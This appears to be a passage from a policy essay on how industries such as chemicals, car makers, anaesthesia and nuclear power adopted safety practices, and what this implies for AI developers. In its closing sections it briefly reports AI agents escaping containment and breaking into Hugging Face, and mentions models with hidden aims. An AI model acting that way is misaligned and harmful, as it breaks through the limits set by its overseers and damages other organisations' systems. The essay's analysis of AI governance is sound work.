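One obvious remedy was outside inspection. In 2002 an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the association had replaced its old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification. Outside certification of the whole system became compulsory in 2005. But *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents either. An auditor who checks that a company has a management system may learn little about its emissions.

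Responsible Care has nevertheless lasted. It operates in more than 50 countries, and the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) counted nearly 1,200 American facilities under outside audit. The program looks like a success by the staged account's criterion, because it has spread and lasted without a law requiring it, but that account has no stage at which anyone asks whether the practice works.

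### The seat belt: invented, fitted, worn

Of these cases, Volvo comes closest to being a lone pioneer, with its three-point seat belt. Its engineer Nils Bohlin designed a belt that crossed the chest and hips and that drivers could fasten with one hand. Three-point belts already existed, but Volvo says the earlier design did not hold the body as well. In 1959 Volvo became the first carmaker to fit the new belt as standard, initially only in Nordic countries. Buyers were sceptical, partly because older belts had been awkward and not very safe.

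Volvo let every other carmaker use the patent. It says it did so immediately, while Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* puts the decision around 1963, when all Volvos had the belt. Either way, rivals could copy the design without paying royalties like those John Kay had demanded for his shuttle. Volvo also produced the kind of visible proof that the staged account requires. In 1967 Bohlin presented a study of 28,000 accidents, which reported that the belt cut the risk of injury or death by up to 75%. Lemelson-MIT credits this study with helping to persuade American officials to require carmakers to fit belts.

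Most Americans then left the belts unfastened. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) recounts that publicity campaigns achieved little. The government then required a device that kept cars, from the 1974 models onwards, from starting until the people in front had buckled up. In a study of 19 cities, 67% of drivers of these cars wore belts, compared with 28% in the previous year's models, which only had a buzzer and a light. Drivers hated the device, and many disconnected it. Congress banned the government from requiring it, and a reminder lasting four to eight seconds replaced it. In a test with rental cars, 13.1% of drivers with the short reminder wore belts, compared with 12.8% of those without it.

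This was a clear case of conservative resistance, and it persisted despite the evidence. A 1985 study for carmakers found that 86% of Americans believed seat belts saved lives but only 41% wore them, according to Marist Poll.

Laws changed this, and carmakers campaigned for them. In 1984 the US transport secretary, Elizabeth Dole, ruled that new cars must have air bags or belts that fastened themselves, but offered to drop the rule if states with two-thirds of the population made people wear ordinary belts. The industry formed a lobbying group, Traffic Safety Now, to campaign for such laws. Carmakers that had shown little enthusiasm for air bags now had good reason to support rules that applied to their customers instead. Too few people were covered by the deadline for the rule to be dropped, but by 1992 belt laws covered 93% of Americans.

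Enforcement mattered as well. In 2002, 80% of people wore seat belts in states where the police could stop a driver just for not wearing one, compared with 69% in other states. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015) reports that the national figure had reached 86% by 2012. The US government estimates that seat belts saved 329,715 lives between 1960 and 2012 (Global NCAP, *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*).

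Carmakers did make some safety improvements before any federal law required them. Doors used to burst open in crashes, letting people be thrown out. The companies began fitting safer latches in 1955 and agreed on a common standard in 1962, which they made much stricter in 1965. Kahane cites crash data in which a door opened in 43% of crashes involving cars built before 1956, compared with 12% for 1967 and 1968 models. The federal rule of 1968 largely copied the industry's own standard. People benefited from better latches without having to change their habits, and all the large companies were fitting them, so none had much to fear from rivals.

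### Which conditions do AI developers have?

| | Shared reputation | Gain to the adopter | Inspection with sanctions | Disaster beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesia | Moderate | High: fewer lawsuits, cheaper insurance | Courts, not inspectors | Many separate deaths | Catastrophic accidents at Harvard fell more than fivefold |
| Nuclear power | Very strong | High: cheaper insurance, fewer shutdowns | Yes, with a regulator behind it | Three Mile Island | Radiation accident rates fell to a sixth |
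| Chemicals | Strong | High for accidents, low for pollution | None at first, outside audits later | Bhopal | Fewer accidents, no gain on pollution |
| Seat belts | Weak | High for the wearer, uncertain for the carmaker | Fines for drivers | Many separate deaths | Use rose to 86% after laws |
| AI developers | Partial | Varies with the practice | Outside evaluators, few sanctions | None on this scale | Too early to measure |

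Four industries are too few to separate four causes, but comparing nuclear power with chemicals helps, because both had a disaster and a shared reputation. Bhopal killed thousands, while the damage at Three Mile Island was contained, yet the nuclear industry changed more. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, point out that nuclear power had fewer companies, that regulation limited competition between them, and that the NRC backed INPO as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". A disaster can lead rivals to set up a joint safety body, but it doesn't seem to make them follow that body's rules.

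AI developers share a reputation to some extent. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic came under pressure as well. But each developer depends much less on its rivals' safety than the nuclear companies did. An AI company can win customers from a rival whose model fails, which a power company usually can't do when a rival's reactor fails. Rees's argument would apply fully only if one AI company's accident could shut down all the others too.

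How much a company gains from a safety practice depends on the practice, as it did in the chemical industry. A developer that stops its agents from escaping protects its own computers and avoids a scandal, while preventing a stranger from making a biological weapon mostly protects other people. OpenAI spent heavily on containing its agents after its accidents. If the chemical companies are a guide, AI companies will do better at the first kind of safety than at the second, and a single score for each company would hide the difference.

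Anaesthetists had the strongest private incentive to adopt safety practices, and it is the hardest to reproduce among AI developers. A patient who wakes up with brain damage knows which hospital was responsible and can sue. Such injuries were also common enough for an insurer to count them and adjust its prices within a few years. Catastrophes caused by AI would be too rare for that, and the victims might never learn which model was involved.

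The outside evaluators and auditors that AI companies have begun to accept are a little like INPO's inspectors, but they aren't backed by a regulator that can shut a company down. Chemical companies went through years of outside audits with no measurable benefit, so having auditors is not much of an achievement by itself. What the auditors measure and what happens when a company fails an audit matter more.

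INPO's method would also be hard for AI companies to copy. Inspectors from rival AI companies would see secrets worth billions of dollars, whereas one power company learns little of commercial value from another's reactor. The National Commission said that oil companies had the same problem and also feared that joint safety work might break competition law. Competition law also limits how far a trade association can punish its members, which is one reason the chemical industry was lenient with its members. Independent bodies such as METR avoid some of these problems, but they have far fewer people than INPO, which employed about 400 and matched the industry's salaries.

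AI also changes faster than these industries. Reactors stay in one place and come in a few known designs, so an inspection every two years is often enough. A frontier developer may release several models in that time. The ASA took three years to go from encouraging pulse oximeters to requiring them, and the chemical industry took sixteen to require outside certification. Anthropic rewrote its safety policy after less than two and a half years.

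The anaesthetists partly solved this problem by stating an objective in each section of their monitoring standards, such as making sure the patient has enough oxygen, and then listing methods for achieving it. This let the committee add the oximeter later without changing the objective. An AI standard could likewise require a company to find out whether its model has a dangerous ability or a hidden aim, without specifying the test. But nobody yet has an instrument that reliably shows a model's aims the way an oximeter shows a patient's oxygen level.
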